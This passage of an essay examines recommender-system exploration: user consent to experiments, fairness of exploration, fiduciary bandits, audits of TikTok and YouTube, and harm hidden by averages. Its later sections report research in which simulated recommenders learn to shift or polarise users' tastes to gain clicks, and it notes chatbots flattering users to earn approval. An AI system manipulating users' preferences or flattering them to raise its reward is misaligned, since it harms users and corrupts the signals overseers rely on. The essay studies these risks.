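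An intention to return is more considered than a click, so this is an improvement in some ways, but it looks like a poor safeguard against compulsion. Frequent return was one of the few things that set the highly likely addicted TikTok users apart, and a system whose goal is to bring people back could count their compulsion as long-term value.

Platforms can also ask people directly what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes, 29% preferred the baseline feed, and the rest had no preference. A structured form filled in by hand did no better than the baseline, so the way of asking matters. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a large-scale Instagram system that recommends videos based on interests people declare in their own words. Independent checks found that 87.2% of the sampled recommendations were on topic.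 In a randomized test, a new method of choosing topics increased by 8.34% the number of declared interests for which people watched a matching video. The engineers counted a video as watched after three seconds, so they still judged the method by a brief measure of engagement.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test, which ran without the platforms' help for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feed or one of five alternatives, such as feeds that favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes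 on X.

This is the best field evidence that changing the goal changes the outcome, because the experiment was large, randomized and independent of the companies. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The effects might have been larger if the researchers had controlled the whole system. Their extension worked only on desktop computers and started from the 30 to 50 posts that each platform's algorithm had already selected.

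### Where a better goal falls short

Direct answers could provide a better signal, but they are scarce. Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, or about one every fifty days for someone who watches 200 videos a day. For nearly every video, the system has to estimate a person's satisfaction from their behaviour and from other people's answers. Those estimates are likely to be worst for people whose reactions are unusual.

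Survey answers are also open to manipulation once a system learns to improve them. A thumbs-up is in effect a one-question satisfaction survey, and a chatbot can earn one by flattering the user. A video recommender has less room to do this because it doesn't write the videos, but it can still favour ones that tell viewers what they want to hear.

Even a perfect measure of benefit would not protect everyone if the platform maximized the average. Suppose, in the two-selves model, that a platform must give everyone the same feed, either plain or richer, with W = 1 and q = 0.5 as before. The plain feed has v = 2.5 and isn't moreish for anyone (p = 0), so each user gets a benefit of 3. The richer feed has v = 3. Nine users in ten find it slightly moreish (p = 0.1) and get 3.9, but the tenth finds it very moreish (p = 0.8) and gets 0. The richer feed raises the average from 3 to 3.5, so the platform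 picks it, and one user in ten goes from a benefit of 3 to none.

To give each person the feed that suits them, the platform has to know who the tenth user is, and the TikTok classifier missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. The platform could instead show everyone the richer feed for a while and watch what happens, but the trial would harm the susceptible users. A good reward signal would then steer the system away from repeating that harm, but it couldn't undo the harm to the first person.

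## The case that experiments on users need consent and limits

A company that shows everyone the richer feed to find out who is susceptible is experimenting on people, even if its reward signal is perfect. Critics of such experiments may accept that exploration is useful and that watch time is a poor goal, but they object that the system selects who bears the risk of a trial, usually without asking or telling that person.

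In *Exploring or Exploiting*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that large-scale experiments on users are not new. But they argue that what they call autonomous experimentation, in which software runs the experiments, carries risks of its own and is reaching services that whole populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. An engineer who sets up an A/B test has to specify both versions beforehand, so a colleague or an ethics board could look at them and object, whereas with a contextual bandit the software chooses what to try on whom and no person approves the individual trial.

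In a talk on the paper, Bird and colleagues applied three principles of research ethics to users. Respect for persons means protecting their autonomy, beneficence means minimizing the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. The same principles organize the Belmont Report, the classic American statement on research with human subjects. The *Respect for Persons* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, explains that the first principle calls for consent even when the researcher thinks the experiment is harmless or beneficial, and for extra protection of people with diminished autonomy. The engineers' evidence that a little exploration does users almost no harm therefore addresses only the risk to users, not the need for their consent.

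### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute began with *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), a study of whether people start to sound happier or sadder when their friends do. For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English.

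Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word (47% of posts) and as negative if it contained at least one negative word (22%). One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a feed loaded, every post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. Users could still see the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

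The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves. The table gives the change relative to the control group, in percentage points of all words written.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who posted that week averaged about 200 words each, so the largest of these effects was one fewer positive word for every five people. No effect exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale. But word counts are a rough measure of mood, and an average is poor evidence of how the experiment affected someone who was already depressed. The study is weak evidence that anyone was hurt, but it can't rule out harm to a few people.

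The dispute was mostly about consent, so it concerned exploration itself, regardless of Facebook's goal or what it did with the results. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked at the time, had decided that its research ethics rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

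After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases under the Common Rule, the US policy on research with human subjects. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow that policy, and the journal let the paper stand. Verma still expressed concern that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with those practices.

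People who accept a policy once, before anyone has thought of the experiment, have at most given general permission. They don't know that some of their friends' posts will be missing this week, and they can't decline except by leaving the site.

Hancock later went through the angry mail he had received and concluded that the biggest problem was probably that Facebook had violated people's expectations, because they saw it as a platform and "platforms don't experiment on people", according to CIO's *Algorithms and experiments make strange bedfellows at SXSW*. He also maintained that experiments with minimal risk don't always need consent. The argument continues, and *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites press coverage of a large, unauthorized experiment in which researchers secretly tested AI persuasion on Reddit users.

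### What asking would cost

Companies have practical reasons for not asking users for consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to choose how a social network responds to accounts it suspects of abuse. Its engineers could not predict which accounts the software would flag, so they would have had to ask either everyone on the network or each person at the moment the system acted. They also expected that people would behave differently if they knew about the study, and that those who agreed to take part would differ from those who refused.

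The last objection is serious when a company wants to learn about all its users. It matters much less when an assistant learns about one person in order to serve that person, as FABLE does with its separate record for each user. A user who declines gets the default behaviour, and those who accept don't need to be typical. Consent is therefore easiest to get when exploration serves to personalize an assistant for one user, although people who know about a trial may still react differently to it.

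### Who carries the burden

Exploration can also be unjust, because it can favour one group of users over another. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) study this problem in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, using an imaginary navigation app whose drivers are all going to the same place over one of two bridges. Of every 10,000 drivers, 9,500 form a majority that can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either, so a recommendation makes a difference only to those 25.

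A UCB algorithm tends to send the 25 drivers over the bridge it has less data on. When everyone uses the app, the app has records of 9,500 trips over the top bridge and 475 over the bottom one. By the formula used earlier for styles A and B, the uncertainty bonus is about 0.04 for the top bridge and 0.20 for the bottom one, so the algorithm sends the drivers over the bottom bridge unless the top one has looked clearly better. If only the minority used the app, it would have records of 475 trips over the bottom bridge and none over the top one, and the algorithm would send the same drivers over the top bridge.

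The majority's use of the app leaves the 25 worse off if the top bridge is faster and better off if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that when the top bridge is faster, the minority's total loss grows with the square root of the number of drivers, while without the majority it would stay below a fixed limit. No algorithm can guarantee the minority the better of the two outcomes. Everyone in the example would prefer the same bridge if they had the choice, so the harm doesn't come from conflicting tastes. More data can make the recommendations worse for some people purely because of how the system explores.

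But the harm in this example is tiny. The proof makes the bridges hard to tell apart by setting the difference between their average rewards at 1/√T for T drivers. With a million drivers, 2,500 have a choice and each loses at most 0.001, for a total of at most 2.5, while a typical trip is worth about 0.5. The theorem shows that one group's presence can hurt another, but not how much this happens in real products. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that the harm nearly vanishes under a greedy algorithm if the options differ enough from one user to the next.

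Some people can avoid the burden of exploration. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that, in several standard settings, someone who can see the results of other people's trials can keep their loss below a fixed limit no matter how long the process lasts. The control group in Meta's test was in a similar position when it shared a ranking model with the users who did the exploring.

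*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) proposes dividing the burden of exploration with a method from the mathematician John Nash, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains. If two groups could gain either 9 and 2 or 5 and 5, they would get 5 and 5, because the product is 25 rather than 18, even though the total gain is smaller. Avoiding exploration can also be unfair. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that always giving each patient the apparently best treatment may slow learning, and that the lack of information may create other kinds of unfairness. In a recommender, a group that the system knows little about could keep getting poor recommendations.

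### A rule that protects each user

In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) look for a way to explore without sacrificing any user. A fiduciary must act in a client's interest. Taken literally, that duty would require a recommender to be greedy, always recommending the option it currently expects to be best for the user. They relax the duty by comparing each recommendation with the user's default, which is what the user would have chosen without the system.

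They consider a strict rule and a looser one:

- Under the strict rule, the system may never recommend an option that it expects to be worse than the default.
- Under the looser rule, it may draw the recommendation by lottery, and the lottery may include a worse option as long as its average is at least as good as the default.

Their example has three options. Each has a fixed value that is the same for everyone, but nobody knows that value until someone tries the option. The default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, option 2 any from 0 to 20, and option 3 any from 0 to 10, so the expected values are 15, 10 and 5. The first user has to get the default, and what the system may do next depends on the value that user gets.

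| Value of the default | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | May try options 2 and 3 | Same |
| 8 | May try option 2 | May also include option 3 in a lottery |
| 12 | No exploration | No exploration |

When the default is worth 8, a lottery that gives option 2 with probability p and option 3 otherwise is allowed if

10p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 8,

so p must be at least 0.6, and option 3 can have a chance of up to 40%. Suppose option 2 then turns out to be worth 9. The system can now give the next user option 3 with a chance of one in four, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8. It pays for further exploration out of the improvement it has already found, and holds that user to an expected 8 when it could have provided 9.

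Protecting each user can deprive later users of larger gains. When the default is worth 12, trying option 2 would lose one user 2 points on average. However, there is a 38% chance that option 2 is worth more than 12, and averaged over all outcomes each later user would gain about 1.7 points. The gains would outweigh the first user's loss after two more users, but both rules forbid the trial however many people would benefit. Bahar and colleagues prove that in the worst cases the looser rule leaves users with only a small fraction of the benefit of unrestricted exploration. Under milder assumptions, with values spread evenly and a default that is only slightly better at the outset, the rule reduces that benefit by at most an eighth.

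The looser rule also protects users less than its name suggests. A user who draws option 3 receives something the system expects to be 3 points worse than the default, even though the lottery is fair. The strict rule avoids this. Other bandit methods cap the total loss relative to a baseline policy, which protects users as a group but could let much of the loss fall on one user.

Neither rule involves consent. Bahar and colleagues also consider users who can refuse a recommendation. Their algorithm picks one user at random from each batch to explore. Everyone has reason to follow its advice because nobody can tell whether a particular recommendation is a trial. A company could announce this policy in advance without undermining it, but it couldn't tell users which recommendations were trials.

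### The reply that untested changes are experiments too

The usual reply is that companies impose untested choices on people all the time. If a company releases version A to everyone on a hunch, its users run the same risks as in a trial, and nobody learns whether B would have been better. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls objecting only to the trial the "A/B illusion". She argues that testing people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing A on everyone.

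In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people object to an experiment even when they accept both policies it compares. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Each participant read that the director would either print it on every doctor's badge, hang it as a poster in every treatment room, or assign patients at random to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badge scored 3.9, the poster 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. Across four of the studies, 18% of those who judged an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy made that complaint, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

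Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation for Meyer and colleagues' results. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that hands out one or the other, even if none of them dislikes experiments. When they reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, experiments scored about the same as each person's less favoured policy (3.48 against 3.44).

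Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below the policy each person liked less. About a quarter of participants objected only to the experiment, while 37% ranked it best of the three. Later replications had mixed results. According to Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, a team of critics reproduced the effect when it repeated an original study exactly, but not consistently in six modified versions. Some people seem to dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the case.

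None of this settles whether companies must get users' consent. Someone who accepts an untested policy but rejects a test of it is inconsistent, but they can fix that either by accepting the test or by demanding a say over the policy too. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy.

Their reply works well when a company would otherwise give everyone A or everyone B, both are acceptable, and nobody knows which is better. One example is a choice between two default answer lengths for an assistant. Everyone in the test gets a version they might have received anyway. Picard, writing about the fairness of adaptive experiments, suggests that an algorithm that adjusts who gets what during the trial could be even fairer to participants, presumably because fewer of them would get the worse version.

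The Facebook study only partly fits the reply. Some researchers had suspected that friends' good news makes people miserable, which would have made the ordinary feed the harmful version, and the experiment produced evidence against their suspicion. But Facebook would hardly have chosen to hide up to 90% of cheerful posts from everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the famous controversies, including this one, arose because the tests contained something objectionable in its own right. Exploration is prone to this problem because a rule such as epsilon-greedy sometimes picks an option that no one would choose for general release.

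The reply also depends on not knowing which option is better for a particular user, and personalization reduces that ignorance. A brisk tone and a warm one may do equally well on average, but if an assistant has a record of a user's bereavement last week, there is reason to expect the brisk tone to be worse for that user, so the two are no longer equally acceptable.

A general release is also easier to challenge than a trial. When a company changes a product for everyone, users can compare what they see, journalists can write about it, and critics can organize. A person in a personalized trial sees only their own version and may never learn that it was a trial. An essay about Facebook quoted in *what we do* (2014) makes the related point that power, deception and autonomy still matter even if every feed is artificial.

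For routine trials, a company could ask users in advance and let them opt out. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients "we don't know if A or B is better" and asking whether they would help to find out. An assistant could do the same when a user first turns on personalization. For sensitive topics, or methods that people might consider manipulative, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends settings where researchers can get consent or explain the experiment afterwards. But someone who opens a chat during a panic attack is in no state to consider a request to try a brisker tone, and an explanation the next day would come too late, so the assistant should not run the trial.

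## Whether feeds follow tastes or change them

Someone who agrees to let a system learn their tastes may not expect it to change those tastes. Suppose a feed shows a football fan cooking videos, and after a few weeks the fan watches them eagerly. The feed may have uncovered an interest the fan always had or created a new one, and the company's data look the same either way. Creating a new interest is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from what the system showed or said.

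A change in taste isn't necessarily bad. Friends and teachers change people's tastes all the time, and the fan may be glad to have learned to cook. But such changes affect how much we can conclude from a user's approval. If tastes stay the same, then the users in Chen and colleagues' test, who engaged with more and more topics each week, were discovering what they liked, and a better reward signal would bring feeds closer to what people want. If feeds change tastes, a user's satisfaction is weaker evidence that the system is serving them well. Surveys have the same problem, because the feed has already influenced the person answering. The case for consent also gets stronger, since the effects of a trial may outlast it.

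### How a trial can change what it measures

A toy model shows the difficulty. Let m be a person's taste for strident political videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose m is also the chance that they finish such a video. Each video moves their taste a tenth of the way towards it. If a strident video sits at 1.0, then

new m = m + 0.1 × (1 − m).

Someone who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.28 after one video and 0.35 after two. Every video leaves nine tenths of the remaining gap, so after n videos

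m = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 0.72 for n = 10. The person's completion rate has risen from 20% to 72%. An engineer who saw only the completion rates could easily conclude that exploration had found a hidden interest.

Now add some mild videos, which the person finishes half the time. A greedy system compares 0.5 for mild videos with 0.2 for strident ones and shows only mild videos. But if exploration happens to include five strident videos in a row, watching them raises the person's taste for strident videos to 0.53, and the greedy system switches to those permanently.

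A system that plans ahead doesn't need such an accident. In a run of 50 videos, mild ones get 25 completions on average and strident ones get about 42, despite their slow start. A system built to maximize total completions therefore does best by showing the strident videos and changing the person's tastes.

The rate of one tenth is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At a rate of one hundredth, ten strident videos would move the person only from 0.20 to 0.28. Real tastes may also work differently, since people can tire of what they see too often or react against it.

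### What audits of TikTok can detect

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a "filter bubble", which is a system's narrow selection of content, from an "echo chamber", which is a change in a person's interest after repeated exposure. People often confuse the two. Outside audits mostly measure the filter bubble, because researchers can record what a feed shows much more easily than what a person wants.

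*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of TikTok's feed depends on what the system has learned about the user. The researchers took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 viewing histories donated by users, and looked for links between each video and the user's earlier behaviour. For example, a video counted as personalized if it shared a hashtag with one the user had liked among the previous 50. A little over half of the videos had such a link. To see how many links arise by chance, they shuffled videos between users, and about 20% of the shuffled videos still had one. Allowing for this noise, they attribute 30% to 50% of the videos to learned interests. The share stayed fairly constant after the first 100 videos.

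Vombatkere and colleagues call the remaining videos exploration, but TikTok may show a video with no visible link to a user's past because it is popular with everyone. We therefore can't tell from the figures how often TikTok deliberately tries something uncertain. The researchers also found that the quarter of users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalized quarter. This comparison is partly circular because likes counted as a sign of personalization, so people who like more videos tend to score higher whatever TikTok does.

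Automated accounts give researchers more control. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 of them in the summer of 2024, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against the account's interest. If they matched, the account liked the video, rewatched it and followed its creator. Otherwise the account moved on after 5% to 10% of the video. Most accounts watched around 3,000 videos over about a week.

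| Account's interest | Videos before the feed responded (average) | Matching videos in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

In most runs the feed responded within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Food made up 2% to 4% of the videos in the first five gaming runs, compared with 52% for accounts with a preference for food.

Variety fell as matching content increased. The correlation between the share of matching videos and the share of new hashtags ranged from −0.71 to −0.92. The published version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), also describes a sharp decline. Part of this decline is almost automatic, because gaming videos tend to use the same gaming hashtags. Even for gaming accounts, about a third of the feed remained unrelated to gaming.

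This is good evidence that TikTok follows interests quickly, but it can't show whether the feed changes them, because each account's tastes were fixed by instruction. Results for food and gaming are also a poor guide to riskier subjects, such as videos that reach people with eating disorders.

Audit findings also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits with new accounts in January and February 2025. The older studies had found that following a creator or liking a video influenced the feed most, but the new one found that watching time did. On the web version, following did not seem to work at all. Choosing a different measure of personalization could also lead to completely different findings. Baumann and colleagues' accounts sent every signal at once, so their main result is less exposed to changes in which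 signal matters most, but they also can't tell which one mattered.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) studied people instead of bots, using browsing sessions with 68 TikTok users and donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. The researchers used an AI model to analyse the videos themselves. On a given day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed frequently. Feeds became more individual over time and did not drift towards whatever was trending. People gave higher ratings to sessions in which the topic changed more.

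These findings count against the idea that a feed locks people into one fixed taste, but they don't show whether feeds follow tastes or change them. When a person moves from football videos to cooking videos, their viewing history records the change but not whether the person or the feed started it.

### The user's part and the recommender's part on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own tastes. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a representative panel of 87,988 US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then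 watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule, such as always choosing the top suggestion in the sidebar.

On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the accounts that replayed real histories. The gap was small for people who watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates what they watch.

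The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar suggestions resembled those a centrist would get. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's current recommendations push viewers towards extremes, but much weaker evidence about where the viewers' preferences came from. A person's next 60 videos may reflect years of following YouTube's suggestions. If earlier recommendations created a liking for partisan videos, this method would count that liking as the user's own. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

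To detect a shift, researchers have to vary what real people see and measure how those people change. Stray and colleagues did this for political feelings in a six-month experiment and found that feeds can change them, though not by much on average. But feelings about a political party differ from an appetite for a kind of video. The lasting rise in viewing after the sleep-reminder campaign comes closer to measuring appetite. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to existing demand, but the campaign could also have built a habit, and higher viewing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

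### When interest feeds on itself

In the toy model, a taste can never go beyond the videos that attract it. Jiang and colleagues study what happens when it can. In their simplest case, a person's interest μ in an item changes each time the system shows it:

new μ = (1 + k) × μ + b.

The toy model has k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, so interest settles at 1. If k is instead +0.1 and b is 0, every showing makes the interest 10% stronger. An interest of 0.2 then grows to 0.52 after ten showings and about 23 after fifty, and keeps growing without limit. Jiang and colleagues call such runaway interest degenerate. They prove that it also occurs in a broad class of random models in which strong interest tends to grow and weak interest tends to shrink.

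They then simulated systems that each showed a user five of 100 items at a time. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Over 5,000 steps, every system except one that chose at random soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. UCB made interests drift more slowly than Thompson sampling did, and a system that knew the user's interests perfectly made them drift faster than either.

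More exploration did not always help. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge, interests drifted faster, because the system happened upon items that strengthened interest more quickly than the ones it would otherwise have shown. Larger amounts slowed the drift again. A steady supply of new items helped the bandit algorithms most, because it kept them from showing the same few items forever.

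All of this depends on how the simulated users are assumed to behave. The theorems show that interest grows unchecked if it reinforces itself in certain ways, but not that human interest reinforces itself in those ways. The remedy may also be harder to apply than it looks, because a platform gets millions of new videos but far fewer new subjects. If a user's taste for gambling in general is growing, a new gambling video will not stop it.

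### When it pays to change the user

In Jiang and colleagues' main simulation, the user's interests drift as a side effect, but a system may also have an incentive to cause the drift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. The incentive is "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, but a change in the training method can make the system do so. In the toy model, for example, the greedy system leaves the person's taste alone until exploration disturbs it, but replacing that system with one that plans 50 videos ahead is enough to make changing the person's taste worthwhile.

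Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for whether a system acts on such an incentive. They compare its recommendations with those the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If any recommendation differs, the system is using its influence on those preferences. They call this user tampering, whether or not the system intends it.

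In one simulation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each recommended article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. With left-wing users, the algorithm typically began by testing left-wing and centrist articles, then recommended mainly right-wing ones, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the simulation, articles from the other side made users more attached to their own, so the algorithm could later get more clicks with left-wing articles. It used the same strategy on every user except the centrist.

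The algorithm learned the strategy on its own, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had designed the simulated users so that it could work. They based this design on studies in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarization, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm will use such a strategy when users are susceptible to it, but it is not evidence that any deployed feed has done so.

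Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to discourage recommenders from changing users' tastes. They score each choice a user makes by the user's current taste, the taste the user started with, and the taste the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they use to approximate natural change. Their system maximizes the sum of the three scores, so it gains less from changing a user's taste to match what it shows.

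In the toy model, the person's taste for strident videos rises from 0.20 to 0.72 after ten of them. If ten random videos with an average level of 0.5 would have raised it to about 0.40, the average of the three scores (0.20, 0.40 and 0.72) is 0.44, which makes strident videos look less successful than the 0.72 alone does.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes adapted to the content they expected to see. The table gives the average total over ten recommendations.

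| Recommender | Scored by current taste | By starting taste | By taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but what its users watched had no value when judged by the tastes they started with. The combined objective largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

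A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. The model still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, but it gave the unpenalized one a total score of 8.9 when the true score was 6.3. They caution that real users are more complex than simulated ones and that they set up the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting tastes.

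The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. If Jiang and colleagues are right about how interest grows, random recommendations are not neutral, because they also push interest to extremes, only more slowly. The penalty would also discourage some changes that people welcome. A feed that helped someone discover pottery would score badly when judged by their starting taste, although engineers cite such discoveries as the main benefit of exploration. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless systems, and suggest treating large shifts as a reason to investigate.

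### People who don't yet know what they like

People often don't yet have a definite taste for a feed to follow or change. They are still finding out what they like, and a system that chooses for them can interrupt that process. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo give the example of a news reader interested in social justice. If the feed identifies this interest correctly and shows little else, the reader may never learn how they would have responded to other subjects, just as a greedy algorithm gets no data on the options it doesn't try.

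Rafieian and Zuo compare users who explore on their own with users who always follow recommendations. The recommender has an advantage because it can predict from other people's ratings the features that a person discovers only by watching a film. In their theoretical model, the benefit of following it keeps growing, so depending on it is rational even for someone who enjoys browsing.

Rafieian and Zuo then ran simulations based on real film ratings. Users who followed the recommender watched better films than those who explored on their own, but they learned less about their own preferences. As a result, they chose worse films when the recommender was taken away. Switching the recommender off at random for a small share of choices let users learn almost as much as independent explorers, and only slightly lowered the quality of what they watched.

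The ratings came from real people, but the users were simulated, updating their beliefs and choosing films by Thompson sampling. Actual viewers may learn less from an evening without recommendations. Still, the proposal is an interesting reversal of ordinary exploration, because the system gives up some control so that the user can explore and gain the information.

A person who is still learning is also harder for a system to understand. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoys them. They mention personalized AI assistants as a case where this matters.

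Suppose the person's regret per choice shrinks towards zero, so that they eventually choose well. The observer can then simply assume that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the total loss from this rule is at most 1 + f(T).

The observer generally can't learn how much the person values options other than their favourite. Someone who tries several genres and settles on thrillers may like comedies almost as much or may detest them, and the choices can look the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any inference method, there is a learner for whom the total error in these estimates grows in proportion to T. An assistant could correctly identify the person's usual favourite and still be unable to tell what to offer when it is unavailable.

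The outlook is better if people keep choosing inferior options at a predictable rate. In a common model of such behaviour, the chance of choosing option a is proportional to

exp(β × R(a)),

where R(a) is the value the person currently places on the option and β measures how closely their choices follow those values. With β = 1, someone who chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% of the time values thrillers about 1 unit more, because the logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the values from these frequencies, provided that the person's own estimates also approach the truth.

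These results are proofs about idealized learners. They assume that each person has fixed true preferences to discover and that the observer only watches. A feed or an assistant helps decide which options the person tries, so it can slow the learning it is meant to observe. A chatbot could do the same by giving answers that reinforce a user's existing beliefs.

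## Whether averages hide harm to vulnerable users

A feed can leave most people's tastes alone and still do serious harm to a few, and an A/B test that reports averages can miss it. Suppose a change to a recommender benefits 98% of users by 1 unit each and costs the other 2% 20 units each. The average gain is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58,

so the change passes its A/B test and the company releases it.

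A company could defend that decision by pointing out that the users who benefit gain more in total than the others lose. But if it could identify the 2% who lose and leave their feeds unchanged, the average gain would be 0.98 and nobody would be worse off.

Now suppose the unit is a minute of viewing, and the change harms the 2% by keeping them on the app 20 minutes too long. The harm then counts as engagement, and the measured gain is 0.98 + 0.40 = 1.38 minutes.

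### How large a test would have to be

A company can add a guardrail metric that counts serious harm directly, but a small test will seldom detect a rise. If 2% of users are vulnerable, meaning more likely than most to be harmed by a given output, a test arm of 10,000 people includes about 200 of them. If a change triples their rate of serious harm from 1% to 3%, the expected number of cases is 2 in the control arm and 6 in the test arm. But even if the change had no effect, eight cases would split at least that unevenly between two equal arms about 29% of the time.

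If the company knows which users are vulnerable, it needs about 770 of them in each arm, or about 38,000 users per arm, to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If it doesn't know, cases among the other users make the rise harder to detect. Suppose 0.1% of the other users suffer the same harm with or without the change. An arm of 10,000 users then has about 12 cases without the change and 16 with it, and the company needs about 135,000 users per arm.

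A platform with billions of users can run tests of that size, so small samples are a weaker excuse for Meta or TikTok than for a start-up. The harder problem for a large platform is that it has no count of cases, because users don't tell it when they relapse into an eating disorder.

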